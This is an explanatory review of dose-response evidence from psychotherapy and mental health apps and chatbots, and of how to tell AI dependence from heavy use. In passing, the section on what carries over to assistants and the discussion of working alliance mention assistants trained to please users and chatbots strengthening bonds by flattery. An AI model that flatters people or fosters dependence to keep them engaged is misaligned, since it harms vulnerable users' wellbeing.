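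People with serious or worsening problems probably both needed more therapy and missed more work, rather than the extra sessions making them ill. The gap remained even after the researchers weighted the data to make the groups more comparable, so the usual statistical adjustments don't necessarily correct for such differences between patients. The records also can't rule out that some people stayed off work partly because their treatment was continuing.

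### Where the two models hold up

Stulz and colleagues could test the models against each other because their 6,375 clients, mostly students at American college counseling centers, filled in a questionnaire at every session. They divided the clients into 14 groups by length of treatment and fitted both a straight line and a log-linear curve to each group's progress. The curve, which shows progress slowing over time, fitted better in every group. Since everyone in a group had stayed for about the same time, the slowdown can't be due to fast improvers leaving early. The groups also improved at different speeds, as Barkham's model predicts. The fitted curve was almost three times as steep for clients who attended three sessions as for those who attended 26 or more.

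*A systematic review and meta-analysis of the good-enough level (GEL) literature* (Bone, Delgadillo and Barkham, 2021) reviewed 15 studies with 114,123 people in the main analyses. All nine studies that measured the speed of improvement found that people who had fewer sessions improved faster. The shape of progress varied more than Stulz's results suggest, with curves more common in short treatments and straight lines in long ones. In one of the larger studies, of 17,490 clients, Nielsen and colleagues found that the number of sessions predicted improvement only when the statistical model also allowed improvement to predict the number of sessions. The most sensible reading of this literature seems to be that sessions and improvement affect each other, since therapy helps people and they stop coming when they have had enough help.

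The studies differ on whether people who attend more sessions end up better. In Barkham's 2006 data, the recovery rate fell as the number of sessions rose, while in Stulz's data it climbed from 32% after three sessions to 63% after 18 to 20, then dropped below 50% in the longest treatments. Bone and colleagues pooled five studies with 46,921 people and found no significant correlation overall (−0.24, 95% confidence interval −0.70 to 0.36).

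That average combines two opposite results. The correlation was −0.63 in the three studies that included only planned endings and +0.47 in the two that included people regardless of how their therapy ended. Bone and colleagues think dropouts explain the difference. Someone who finds the first session useless and never returns has few sessions and no improvement, and enough such people will make longer therapy look better. Without them, the data consist mainly of people who stayed until they were well enough, whether that took 3 sessions or 12. This is plausible, but the first three studies were British and the other two American, so differences between health services could also contribute.

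The same point explains Barkham's figure of 88% recovery after a single session, which covers people who, with their therapist's agreement, needed only one. Robinson and colleagues note that in studies of brief guided self-help, fewer than 10% of all clients reached remission in under four sessions. Both figures can be right because Barkham's is a percentage of the few who finished early, while the self-help figure is a percentage of everyone who started.

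### How wide the useful range is

Robinson and colleagues reviewed 26 studies of routine care and looked for a useful range of sessions in each. The range starts when at least half of the people who will respond have done so, and ends when further sessions stop adding responders. For common mental health problems, it ran from 4 to 26 sessions. For guided self-help, which follows a fixed program and treats mild or moderate depression and anxiety, it was only 4 to 6.

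One study gave a figure as high as 54 sessions, but it covered the clients of a single therapist, two-thirds of whom had personality disorders. For people with eating disorders or intellectual disabilities, the reviewers found no clear relation between the length of therapy and its outcome.

Even the 4-to-26 range is uncertain. None of the studies had a control group, so some of the people who recovered by session 10 would have recovered without therapy. Only five studies adjusted properly for other influences on the outcome. Many clinics also limit the number of sessions, and researchers can't observe the benefit of a twentieth session at a clinic that stops at twelve. Few studies followed clients long enough to show whether the improvement lasted.

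Robinson and colleagues recommend that therapists formally review progress at points within the range: session 4 in guided self-help and session 8 in conventional therapy, when most of the improvement has usually appeared. If a client hasn't improved by then, the therapist looks for what is preventing progress, changes the approach and continues for a trial period, which can run up to session 26. Bone and colleagues reach a similar position, which they call "boundaried responsive regulation". In this approach, the client's progress determines the length of therapy, within limits that come from research on large groups.

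Recent work on depression suggests the same. *Patient and course of care factors impacting time to response and remission* (2026) reports that, of the patients who responded, about 96% had done so at least once by 12 to 24 sessions. This figure excludes patients who never responded. The paper also cautions that a simple session limit probably isn't enough to get the full benefit of therapy, because the time people need depends on how complex their problems are and how their symptoms change over time.

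### Trials that assign the dose

Random assignment removes the problem of self-selected dose. If the invented clinic randomly assigned half its clients to 3 sessions and half to 12, each group would contain equal numbers of fast and slow clients. Assuming that fast clients gain nothing beyond 12 points, the 3-session group would gain 7.5 points on average and the 12-session group 12. The difference is a benefit of 4.5 points that the clinic's ordinary records did not show. But this is only an average, and the whole benefit would have gone to the slow clients.

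Few trials have compared shorter with longer courses of psychotherapy. In *The difference between shorter- versus longer-term psychotherapy for adult mental health disorders*, Juul, Jakobsen and colleagues (2023) found 19, with 3,447 participants in total, and judged all 19 to be at high risk of bias. Four trials tested cognitive behavioral therapy, a structured treatment that works on thoughts and habits, for anxiety. The shorter and longer versions differed by 0.08 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.47 to 0.63, so either version could have a moderate advantage.

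Only three of the 19 trials were large enough to detect or rule out a realistic effect on their own. One compared 20 weeks and three years of psychodynamic therapy (which explores feelings and relationships) for depression and anxiety disorders, and found no evidence of a difference in symptoms or daily functioning. Another compared 6 and 12 months of treatment for borderline personality disorder, with a similar result. In the third, adding booster sessions to an internet-based program for depression and anxiety helped. These results make it hard to assume that longer therapy is better, but they don't show that short therapy is enough for everyone.

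The trials also varied different aspects of treatment length. Some compared 8 sessions with 16. Others gave everyone ten sessions but fitted them into two weeks for one group, or changed the number of minutes per session. A developer testing "less use" of an assistant would similarly have to choose between fewer days, fewer messages and shorter conversations, which may have different effects.

Statisticians have tried to learn more from trials that didn't assign the dose. Payne, Stringer and colleagues (2025), in *Reviewing methodological approaches to dose-response modelling in complex interventions*, searched for methods suited to treatments such as psychotherapy and found only seven eligible papers. One approach compares people who, judging by their recorded characteristics, were equally likely to attend a given number of sessions. It fails when something unrecorded, such as a job loss,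 affects both attendance and outcome.

The most promising approach uses an instrumental variable. Suppose a trial randomly offers people therapy or no therapy, and those offered it attend as many sessions as they like. The random offer is the instrumental variable because it affects how many sessions people attend but, by assumption, affects their outcome in no other way. If the therapy group attends 8 sessions on average, the other group attends none, and the therapy group improves by 4 points more, the estimated benefit is 4 / 8 = 0.5 points per session. People's choices about how many sessions to attend don't bias this estimate, because it compares everyone who was offered therapy with everyone who wasn't.

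The basic form of this calculation, however, assumes that each session adds the same benefit, which contradicts the diminishing returns that most other studies find. To estimate a curve, researchers must choose its shape in advance and usually need a second instrument, which is rarely available. Payne and colleagues therefore regard randomizing people to different doses as the gold standard. They also surveyed seven clinical researchers, who generally felt they lacked the information to choose a dose when planning a trial. The researchers said trial teams base the choice on published studies and clinical guidelines, but also on practicality and cost.

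### What carries over to assistants

Diminishing returns probably carry over to AI assistants when a person keeps returning with the same problem. The fifth conversation about whether to leave a job is likely to add less than the first. The pattern may not hold when the problems are new. Ana, the bookkeeper, brings different invoices every week, and the hundredth correct answer may save her as much time as the first. To tell whether heavy use has stopped helping, a developer therefore has to know whether the person is returning with new tasks or the same one.

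The finding that individuals vary carries over more firmly to AI assistants. Among people with common mental health problems in broadly similar treatment, the useful amount ranges from 4 to 26 sessions. The users of a general assistant differ far more in what they want and how fast they get it. A developer can use an average over all of them to judge whether a change to the product helped overall, but not whether any one person has had enough.

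The most useful idea to borrow is stopping by outcome. Lambert, Hansen and Finch worked out typical recovery curves for patients who started at different levels of distress, and used them to flag people who were improving less than expected. They then passed this information to the therapists. Stulz and colleagues likewise advise health services to allocate therapy by each client's measured improvement instead of a fixed number of sessions. This approach doesn't require anyone to know the right dose beforehand, only to check now and then whether the person is getting better. (How a product might make such checks is a separate problem, since most people don't want a symptom questionnaire with their recipes.)

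The session counts from therapy research don't carry over to AI assistants. Even in therapy, Payne and colleagues doubt that the number of sessions measures how much of the active treatment a client receives. The number of messages is an even cruder measure, because a two-word thank-you and a long account of a divorce each count as one.

An assistant's user also has no trained therapist to help judge when to stop. The good-enough level model relies on somebody noticing that the client is well enough, and in therapy either the client or the therapist can notice. An assistant trained to please its users is a poor substitute for the therapist. Therapy also has practical limits, since each session takes an hour and a journey, often costs money, and in a public clinic uses a place that someone on the waiting list needs. One more conversation with a chatbot at midnight has almost none of these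 limits, so people may go on well past the point where they would have stopped seeing a therapist.

Assistant use has no planned ending, so someone who stops because the problem is solved looks the same in the logs as someone who gives up after two bad answers. Usage data therefore resemble data from the therapy studies that included every kind of ending, in which the number of sessions correlated positively with recovery. If a developer finds that its heaviest users report the best results, that may be because the people the assistant didn't help left early.

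## Separating useful use from mere use in digital mental health

People who leave therapy early complicate the data on it. In digital mental health, they account for most of the data, because a typical app for anxiety or depression loses nearly all its users within two weeks.

### How quickly people stop using mental health apps

In *Objective User Engagement With Mental Health Apps*, Baumel, Muench and colleagues (2019) studied 93 Android apps with at least 10,000 installs each, using records from a commercial panel of phone users. Among the 59 apps with retention data, the median app was opened by 69.4% of new users the next day, 3.9% on day 15 and 3.3% on day 30. These figures overstate the losses somewhat, because they count only people who opened the app on that exact day. Someone who meditates with an app every Sunday has a one-in-seven chance of being counted on day 30. Even so, on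 an average day, only 4% of the people who had the median app on their phones opened it.

Newer chatbot apps seem to keep people longer, at least those who pay. McAlister, Jewell and Huberty, in *Real-World Engagement With a Generative AI Conversational Agent for Mental Health Support* (2026), analyzed the records of 5,082 American subscribers to Mental, a chatbot app marketed mainly to men. Between October 2024 and March 2026, 30.6% of them had only one session and 25% had ten or more. The study excluded 10,224 American users without a paid subscription, who had probably invested less in the app, so the figures aren't comparable with Baumel's.

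The paper also reports a "session-to-session return rate" of 92.6%, meaning the share of sessions that the same user followed with another. This rate is a poor guide to the typical user's behavior. Each user has exactly one last session, so the rate depends almost entirely on the average number of sessions per user. With an average of 11.7, it comes to 1 − 1/11.7, or about 91%, close to the published figure. A few heavy users can raise that average a great deal. They may also partly explain why people returned even after about 88% of the sessions they had rated one star out of five. McAlister and colleagues suggest that people returned after these sessions because they needed help and had few alternatives, but add that frequent return could reflect overreliance.

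Participants in clinical trials stay much longer. According to HCPLive (2025), a 2025 meta-analysis of trials of depression and anxiety apps found that an average of 18.6% of participants dropped out, rising to 28.4% by follow-up. Reminders and human contact reduced dropout, but game-like features didn't. The investigators warned that people who join trials are more motivated than the general public.

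With losses this large, many researchers came to treat more use as success. If a program lowers symptoms by 4 points in people who finish it and does nothing for those who quit, the average benefit is 0.8 points when 20% finish and 1.6 when 40% do. *User Experience, Engagement, and Popularity in Mental Health Apps*, a 2022 study, calls engagement with most of these apps "abysmal" and the biggest challenge they face. A 2016 review, *The Effectiveness of Prompts to Promote Engagement With Digital Interventions*, suggests non-use as one possible reason for the small average effects of digital health programs, and cites studies in which people who used a program more benefited more.

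The calculation assumes that people who stay because of reminders would gain as much as those who stayed by choice. It also assumes that people who quit gained nothing, which is often wrong.

### Effective engagement

Marek, an invented user, has panic attacks on crowded trains. He downloads an app that teaches him to breathe slowly, with a long exhale, and practices with it at home for a few evenings. Then he starts using the technique on the train without needing the app.

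| Week | Days Marek opened the app | Times he used the technique | Panic attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| 8 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The developer can see only the first of these columns. In its retention figures, Marek is a lost user, just like someone who found the app dull and deleted it.

Yardley, Spring and colleagues, in *Understanding and Promoting Effective Engagement With Digital Behavior Change Interventions* (2016), proposed a different goal for such cases: effective engagement, which they define as "sufficient engagement with the intervention to achieve intended outcomes". For Marek, eleven days was enough. A person who takes medication three times a day might need short reminders for years. *Developing and Evaluating Digital Interventions to Promote Behavior Change in Health* (2017), a set of recommendations from an international workshop,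 also contrasts one thorough period of learning with brief prompts over a long time.

The definition depends on a distinction between using the product and doing the activity that helps. In *Understanding Health Behavior Technology Engagement*, Cole-Lewis, Ezeanochie and Turgiss (2019) call engagement in the health behavior "Big E" to distinguish it from engagement with the product. Either can happen without the other. Marek does the breathing exercise without opening the app, while a study cited in *Did Usage of Mental Health Apps Change during COVID-19?* (2022) found that some returning users of the program Mindfulness Coach opened it without doing the exercises. *Engaging Users in the Behavior Change Process With Digitalized Motivational Interviewing* (2020) notes that long sessions can also mean an app is hard to use.

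Continued use is just as ambiguous as stopping. Suppose Lena, another invented user, opens the same app every night in week 8 because she can't settle without the recorded voice. The retention figures count her as a success, though she hasn't learned to calm herself. Yardley and colleagues mention this possibility and call it dependence on the guidance. (Lena may also simply like the voice, and a log can't settle which it is.)

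Effective engagement is hard to use as a target because nobody can calculate it in advance. A developer has to measure the outcome for a particular product and kind of user, then determine how much use was enough to achieve it. The developer also has to decide whose intended outcome counts. Yardley and colleagues note that a program may give people information or reassurance they value even if it doesn't change anyone's behavior.

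Some of the users in Baumel's data may have been like Marek. The median share of users who opened the app on day 30 was zero for breathing-exercise apps, compared with 4.7% for meditation apps and 6.1% for mood trackers. Baumel and colleagues suggest that people may have learned the breathing exercises and stopped using the app, whereas guided meditations are suited to repeated listening. Boredom could also explain the difference. The median for breathing apps had already reached zero by day 15, the sample included only seven of them, and the panel data did not include how users felt.

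### Woebot users who improved most while using the app least

Choosing between these explanations requires data on both use and symptoms. Hoffman, Flom and colleagues collected both for *User Engagement Clusters of an 8-Week Digital Mental Health Intervention* (2023), a study of Woebot, a chatbot that offers mood tracking, short lessons and exercises from cognitive behavioral therapy. They enrolled 256 American adults for eight weeks, paid them up to $100 each, and had complete data for 202.

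For each week, the researchers counted the days a person opened the app and the messages, exercises and lessons they completed. They also asked about the person's working alliance with Woebot, which in therapy research means agreement on goals and how to reach them, along with a personal bond. In week 8, they asked how far people had applied Woebot's suggestions in daily life. A clustering algorithm then grouped people with similar answers and usage.

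The 63 people Hoffman's team named "efficient engagers" used the app least. They also improved the most on depression, by 5.3 points on a 24-point questionnaire, compared with 2.4 points for the 81 "typical utilizers". A third group, which started with heavy use and then tapered off, improved by 4.0 points. Efficient engagers' stress also fell more than typical utilizers', but the groups didn't differ significantly on anxiety. Among efficient engagers, 71% had applied the suggestions to a large or very large extent, compared with 44% of typical utilizers.

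This looks like Marek's case, but the evidence for it is weak. The differences in app use between the groups were small, with overlapping error bars. At the start, the efficient engagers reported more resilience and had slightly higher depression scores, which left those scores more room to fall. People also answered the question about applying advice in week 8, when they filled in the final symptom questionnaire. Someone who feels better that week may remember the advice as more useful and themselves as more diligent. When the team clustered people using app records alone, the groups were less distinct.

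An earlier study of a 14-week program used only app records, which avoids the problem of memory. Hoffman and colleagues report that Chien and colleagues (2020) found the largest fall in depression among people who used the program heavily and then quickly stopped. The heaviest users had the second-largest fall, and every group improved. The good-enough level model would predict this order, since people who improve fast have a reason to leave.

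### Two chatbots with opposite-looking results

McAlister (2026), in *Patterns of Engagement With an AI Conversational Agent for Mental Health*, asked whether the timing of use matters apart from its amount. The study matched survey responses from users of the Mental app with their app records and kept the 112 people who had completed at least five sessions. One index measured whether a person's sessions tended to be long or short. The Gini coefficient measured whether their use was spread evenly over the days (near 0) or concentrated in bursts (near 1). Splitting both measures at the median gave four groups.

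| Pattern of use | Average sessions | Average total minutes | Depression (0–24) | Anxiety (0–21) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long sessions in bursts | 30 | 367 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| Long sessions, evenly spread | 64 | 1,022 | 8.3 | 8.0 |
| Short sessions in bursts | 12 | 181 | 6.2 | 6.0 |
| Short sessions, evenly spread | 13 | 172 | 10.6 | 10.0 |

The two groups with short sessions spent almost the same total time in the app, yet their average anxiety scores differed by four points. A developer who tracked only minutes would have seen almost no difference between them. The groups still differed on depression and anxiety after McAlister adjusted for age, gender and total minutes.

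The survey measured symptoms once, with no starting score, so nobody knows who improved, and the results don't establish that people should use a chatbot in bursts. Symptoms can also affect how people use the app, since those who feel bad every day have a reason to open it every day and those who feel bad twice a year will use it in bursts. The survey also included former users, so someone who used the app intensively for three weeks, recovered and left would probably count as a concentrated user.

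The result is also fragile. When McAlister included everyone with at least two sessions, the pattern of use accounted for only 2–3% of the variation in symptoms, rather than 13–18%, and the associations were no longer significant. McAlister reasonably argues that the indices need at least five sessions to be stable, but nearly half of the survey's respondents had fewer.

In therapy, regular attendance tends to go with better results. McAlister suggests this is because a clinician sets the schedule, while app users decide when to use the app. This is the problem of self-selected dose again, but with timing instead of the number of sessions.

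Results for Ash, a chatbot from Slingshot AI, at first seem to support the view that more use is better. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports on 305 adults who started with at least moderate depression or anxiety and used Ash for nine hours on average. After six weeks, their mean depression score had fallen from 15.5 to 10.8 on a 27-point scale, and the abstract reports that engagement "was associated with improving outcomes".

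In the supplement, each extra day of use in a two-week period was associated with an additional 0.15-point fall in depression across all participants, or 1.5 points for ten extra days. Minutes of use had no significant relation to depression. Neither days, minutes nor words typed had any relation to anxiety.

Hull's team then grouped participants by how their symptoms had changed and looked at each group separately. Each extra day of use went with 0.22 points less improvement among the 48% classed as non-responders, but with about 0.14 points more among steady improvers and about 0.27 points more among rapid improvers. The paper's main text reports a coefficient of −0.365 per day for steady improvers, but this is the difference from the non-responders. The slope within the group is 0.223 − 0.365, or about −0.14.

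Because the groups were defined by outcome, a developer can't use these slopes to judge whether more use would help a new user. They do show how an average can mislead. Roughly half the sample used Ash more in periods when they were doing worse, perhaps because they were looking for help that Ash wasn't giving them. If Slingshot had aimed for more active days, it would have counted these people's extra visits as progress.

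Unlike these studies, the trial of Therabot, a generative chatbot from Dartmouth College, had a control group. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz and colleagues (2025) assigned 210 adults either to use Therabot for four weeks or to join a waiting list. Among those with depression, depression scores fell by about six points with the chatbot and by less than three on the waiting list. The team that built Therabot also ran the trial.

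This trial is the best evidence here that a chatbot designed for therapy can reduce symptoms. But it randomized only access to the chatbot and let participants choose how much to use it, so it doesn't show whether the tenth hour of use helped as much as the first. The result also doesn't apply directly to general assistants, which have been tested in separate trials.

### Missing dropouts and authors with a stake

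A 2021 meta-analysis by Gan and colleagues found that people who engaged more with digital programs tended to improve more by the end of treatment. However, McAlister describes the links between amount of use and improvement as weak and inconsistent, and Hoffman and colleagues cite studies that found no link, or better outcomes with less use. Most of this evidence is correlational, and pooling studies doesn't remove the problem that people choose how much they use a program.

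The largest gap in the data concerns people who left. *Improving Mental Health and Well-Being Through the Paradym App* (2025) reports significant improvement in anxiety, depression and well-being, but only among the 787 of 3,237 users (24%) who filled in the questionnaires again. If the other 76% didn't improve at all, the average benefit across all users would be about a quarter of the reported one. If many of them left because they felt better, the average benefit could be larger than reported.

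Hull and colleagues excluded anyone who didn't complete at least one follow-up, and only 160 of their 305 participants filled in the last questionnaire. In the Mental survey, 13 respondents had tried the chatbot just once. Their average depression score, 12.1, was higher than that of people with more sessions. They may have been too unwell to continue, or the first session may have put them off, but a study that requires five sessions would exclude them in either case.

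Most of the authors also had a financial connection to the product they studied. Woebot Health funded the Woebot study and employed eight of its nine authors. Researchers at Fit Minded, a firm that the app's developer pays, wrote both Mental studies, although they fixed their analysis plans before seeing the data and their pay didn't depend on the results. Slingshot AI employs two of the Ash study's four authors, partly funded a third, and gave the fourth advisor shares.

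A company benefits from the finding that light users do well if its users leave early, and from the finding that use and improvement go together if its users are loyal. The numbers may be accurate in both cases, so readers should be most careful about which relation was chosen for the abstract.

### Measures that did better than total use

A few measures tracked outcomes more closely than volume of use did, and working alliance had the best timing of these. In the Ash study, alliance in week 2 accounted for 9% of the variation in depression outcomes at week 6 and 11% for anxiety, which no measure of use predicted. Participants rated alliance a month before the outcome was measured, so a good mood in the final week can't have affected their ratings. Early improvement could have, since people who felt better after two weeks had reason to rate Ash highly.

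Maximizing alliance would be risky for a developer, however, because the scale includes the user's personal bond with the chatbot, which a model can strengthen by flattering people. Hoffman and colleagues put more weight on the other two parts, whether the user and the chatbot agree on a goal and on how to reach it. They think efficient engagers may have done well because they arrived knowing what they wanted. A developer could ask users about their goals without asking whether they feel close to the product.

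Days of use tracked outcomes slightly better than minutes did in the Ash study, and the spacing of sessions added some information beyond total time in the Mental study. Each finding comes from a single sample, and neither is easy to interpret, because frequent visits were associated with improvement in one study and worse symptoms in the other.

The most useful measure for a case like Marek's is whether people apply what they learned. It separated the Woebot group with the best results from the others, and it fits how a skill is supposed to work. But it relies on memory. Yardley and colleagues warn that few users can accurately recall why they stopped using a program, so asking Marek why he left may get a poor answer. He can probably say how many times he used the breathing technique this week, but asking may also remind him to use it. A developer that asks often enough is influencing the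 result as well as measuring it.

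## Telling dependence from heavy use

Lena opens her app every night to hear the recorded voice. She may depend on it or simply like it, and the difference would show only if the app disappeared. To tell the two apart without taking the app away, a developer has to define dependence and measure it using more than visit counts.

### Four patterns that look alike

Researchers haven't agreed on terms for problematic AI use. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies of it and found that many used "dependence", "overreliance" and "addiction" interchangeably. One team wrote that AI dependency was now recognized as a form of behavioral addiction, while another wrote in the same year that dependence is generally less severe than addiction. A study of "reliance" was about emotional bonding, and one of "problematic use" was about cheating and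 plagiarism. Two findings about "AI dependence" may therefore concern different problems.

It helps to separate four patterns, shown here with invented examples.

| Pattern | Example | If the assistant went offline for a week |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy use | A programmer exchanges 300 messages a day with an assistant while building an app | She switches to another tool and works a little more slowly |
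| Practical reliance | Ana, the bookkeeper, lets the assistant reconcile the accounts and has forgotten how to do it herself | The accounts are late or contain mistakes |
| Emotional dependence | A widower talks to the assistant every night and can't calm down without it | He is distressed and sleeps badly |
| Compulsive use | A student asks 40 times a night whether a mole is cancerous, though the answers no longer reassure him and he has tried to stop | He is anxious at first and may later be relieved |

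The programmer sends by far the most messages but has the least trouble, while the widower may send only ten a night. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* notes that people with similar amounts of use can differ in whether they casually enjoy the AI or rely on it as a central way of managing their emotions.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and MIT, compared very heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode with randomly chosen voice users. The heavy users had been among the top 1,000 on at least one day. In a survey with 4,076 responses, they were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and slightly more distressed by changes to its voice or personality. But the two groups answered broadly alike, and most people in both did not see ChatGPT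 as a friend. The survey was voluntary, so it may have missed the people with the most serious problems. Across the project as a whole, very high use was associated with more signs of dependence, so the amount of use is evidence of dependence, but only weak evidence.

Emotional dependence and compulsive use both fit the definition of dependence as use that a person finds hard to reduce, is distressed to lose, or continues despite harm. Practical reliance often doesn't, since most people who rely on a calculator aren't harmed by it. But practical reliance can still do harm without any emotional bond. In the studies Dagnino and colleagues reviewed, overreliance was associated with weaker skills and worse performance when the AI was unavailable. Ana, for example, may feel no distress until an auditor asks her to explain the accounts.

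The patterns can also overlap or develop into one another. The widower, for example, may have started by asking for help with his wife's pension. People can also use a chatbot compulsively without feeling affection for it. Neuroscience News describes a study of hundreds of user experiences that identified three addictive patterns: role-play, emotional attachment, and endless loops of questions and answers. The student with the mole fits the last pattern, so a questionnaire about friendship with chatbots would not identify him.

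### Liking and wanting

The student keeps asking although he gets little from the answers. A possible explanation comes from addiction researchers, who distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually occur together, but *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes experiments that separated them. Rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in certain brain regions never voluntarily ate or drank, but they still made the facial expressions that indicate pleasure when researchers put a sweet solution into their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food more without increasing their signs of enjoyment.

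According to Robinson and Berridge's theory, repeated drug use makes this wanting system more reactive in vulnerable people. Cues such as a familiar place then trigger stronger urges, so wanting can grow out of proportion to liking, whether or not liking falls.

People may not notice their urge to use something. In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose and another for saline. They said both buttons were worthless and that they were trying them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. A developer could therefore miss part of the urge by only asking people how much they want to use a product, but can't tell from behavior alone whether they enjoy it.

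In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) applied the distinction between liking and wanting to chatbots. They measured liking by asking people after each conversation how engaging and likeable the chatbot was. Their main sign of wanting was separation distress, meaning how sad people felt when the conversations ended, which they measured each week. In their four-week trial, when chatbots tried to build a bond, people's liking for them fell while separation distress grew.

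Wanting without liking is a warning sign because it rules out the most reassuring explanation for more frequent use, which is that the person enjoys the assistant more. Someone who opens it more often each month but enjoys it less is coming back for some other reason.

A gap between liking and wanting can have a harmless cause, such as a tax deadline. It is more worrying when nothing outside the product requires the use. Kirk and colleagues point out that in healthy human relationships, excitement fades while attachment deepens. They therefore asked whether people felt understood by the chatbot and connected to it, and those ratings fell too.

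Separation distress is also an imperfect measure of wanting, because people can be sad to finish a novel without feeling any urge to start it again. Kirk's team measured feelings, not brain activity, so the results don't show that chatbots affect the dopamine system as drugs do. Even among people who try heroin, only 25–40% become addicted, according to Robinson and Berridge. If chatbots have a similar effect, it probably also falls mainly on a minority, so average ratings of liking and wanting could look healthy even if some users were dependent.

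### What the questionnaires ask

The OpenAI and MIT studies measured emotional dependence with the nine-item Affective Dependence Scale and problematic use with the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale. Psychologists developed the affective scale to measure dependence on other people, and researchers adapt it by replacing the person with a chatbot. One adapted item reads, "Honestly, I always need AI chatbots to be available." Another item, about unbearable emptiness when a chatbot "distances itself from me", makes more sense for a partner than for a program.

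The problematic use scale measures something closer to compulsion. Respondents report, for example, whether they open a chatbot without meaning to, put off necessary tasks, lose sleep or hide how much they use it.

People usually answer the affective items on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), so nine answers total between 9 and 45. A higher score means more signs of dependence, but it doesn't show which ones. Someone who answers 3 to all nine items scores 27, as does someone who answers 5 to three items and 2 to the other six. If those three items are about being unable to bear losing the chatbot, the second person may need help, while the first may just have chosen the middle option every time.

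The items can also fail to separate the patterns in the table above. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* warns that some measures built on addiction symptoms may not distinguish emotional from functional dependence. For example, Ana and the widower could both agree with "I rely too much on AI chatbots", an item from another scale, for unrelated reasons.

### When people and scales disagree

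In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) compared such scales with people's own judgment. They surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used AI chatbots at least once a week. Seventy-four agreed somewhat or strongly that they felt dependent. But both they and the other 216 scored on the "disagree" side overall on every dependence scale.

The table gives the median answers to some of the items, in shortened wording. Answers run from 1 to 5 for affective dependence and from 1 to 4 for the other two scales.

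| Scale and item | People who felt dependent | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Affective dependence: always needs chatbots to be available | 2.5 | 1 |
| Affective dependence: could not bear to lose access | 1 | 1 |
| Problematic use: becomes fully absorbed | 3 | 1 |
| Problematic use: opens chatbots without having meant to | 2 | 1 |
| Problematic use: loses sleep because of excessive use | 1 | 1 |
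| AI dependence: relies too much on chatbots | 2 | 1 |
| AI dependence: has tried to cut down and failed | 1 | 1 |

Answers to some items did differ between the groups, so the scales were measuring something. But the typical person who felt dependent didn't report losing sleep or trying and failing to cut down, and even disagreed that they relied too much.

Milton and colleagues conclude that researchers should rebuild the measures around users' own experience, but the participants' written answers suggest a simpler reading. These young adults mostly took dependence to mean practical reliance. They described handing over schoolwork, decisions and code, and feeling their skills fade. A programmer noticed their coding skills "begin to atrophy" as they spent more time reviewing code than writing it. Only five of the 74 used chatbots for company. The questionnaire may have encouraged this broad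 meaning, since it mentioned that people can be "dependent" on glasses to see. If most participants did mean practical reliance, the scales may measure emotional dependence and compulsion adequately but not cover what worried most of these people.

Some participants, though, described more than reliance on a tool. One felt they had to talk to a chatbot to feel better when they had a big emotion such as anxiety. Another felt almost helpless without one, even though they knew they could learn new things unaided. A developer that looked only at total scores on the scale could overlook both cases.

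The study also found that how dependent people felt correlated more strongly with how often they used chatbots (0.53) than with an increase in use over time (0.35) or session length (0.17, not significant by the team's criteria). The typical person who felt dependent used chatbots several times a day, compared with several times a week for the others, but didn't have longer sessions.

Some American state laws on companion chatbots require a warning after three hours of use, but a person who checks every small decision with an assistant may never have a session longer than five minutes. The finding that links frequent use to dependence is partly circular, because participants often gave frequent use as a reason for calling someone dependent. People also reported their own frequency, and those who already worried about their use may have noticed it more. Frequency is probably a better reason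 for a closer look than session length, but it would also flag a bookkeeper with a busy week.

### Whether to call it addiction

Some psychologists object to talk of chatbot addiction, partly because it can mistake ordinary reliance on a tool for a disorder. In *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025) counted at least four scales for ChatGPT addiction, all modeled on the criteria for substance use disorders. They argue that the label requires convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, psychological distress and difficulty functioning, and that existing studies don't provide it. They worry that if the label is used without this evidence, people with ordinary habits could receive needless treatment and regulators could restrict useful tools.

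A review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo, reached a similar position and extended it to attachment. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the team examined 12 original studies of robots and chatbots. The review found meaningful connections, but not enough evidence of either true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioral addiction.

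A person who is attached to someone, in the sense used here, wants to stay close to them, turns to them in distress, uses them as a secure base for exploring the world, and is distressed by separation. The widower in the table clearly meets two of these conditions, since he uses the assistant to calm down and misses it when it is gone. But it may not give him the confidence to go out and meet people, and he may use it to avoid doing so.

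The review shows that studies often used words their measurements couldn't support. In one study, 90% of student users of Replika felt moderate to high social support from the app, which is little evidence of whether they could stop using it. The review doesn't show that attachment or addiction never happens. Its set of twelve studies is small and admittedly incomplete, and two of them had not been peer reviewed. The team also had to reconstruct and recheck its list of sources because the original search records were lost.

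Others think an addiction framework fits. Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, argue that addiction doesn't require a drug, and that intensive chatbot use may destabilize some vulnerable people. Their paper is a viewpoint based on emerging clinical observations. Those observations, along with the user accounts of conflict and relapse that Neuroscience News describes, make it hard to deny that some people have serious problems, but we can't tell from either source how common these problems are.

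Developers can act before this dispute is settled, because researchers can measure harm without making a diagnosis. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, an editorial from October 2026, proposes assessing whether people have lasting distress or trouble in daily life when they must adapt to losing a particular AI relationship. It presents this as a framework for testing, not an established syndrome, and accepts that a strong bond can support someone's life. The editorial also describes Kasturiratna and Hartanto's 15-item AI Attachment Scale, which separates emotional closeness from the use of AI in place of human contact. For a product team, a rise in people replacing human contact with AI would be the greater concern.

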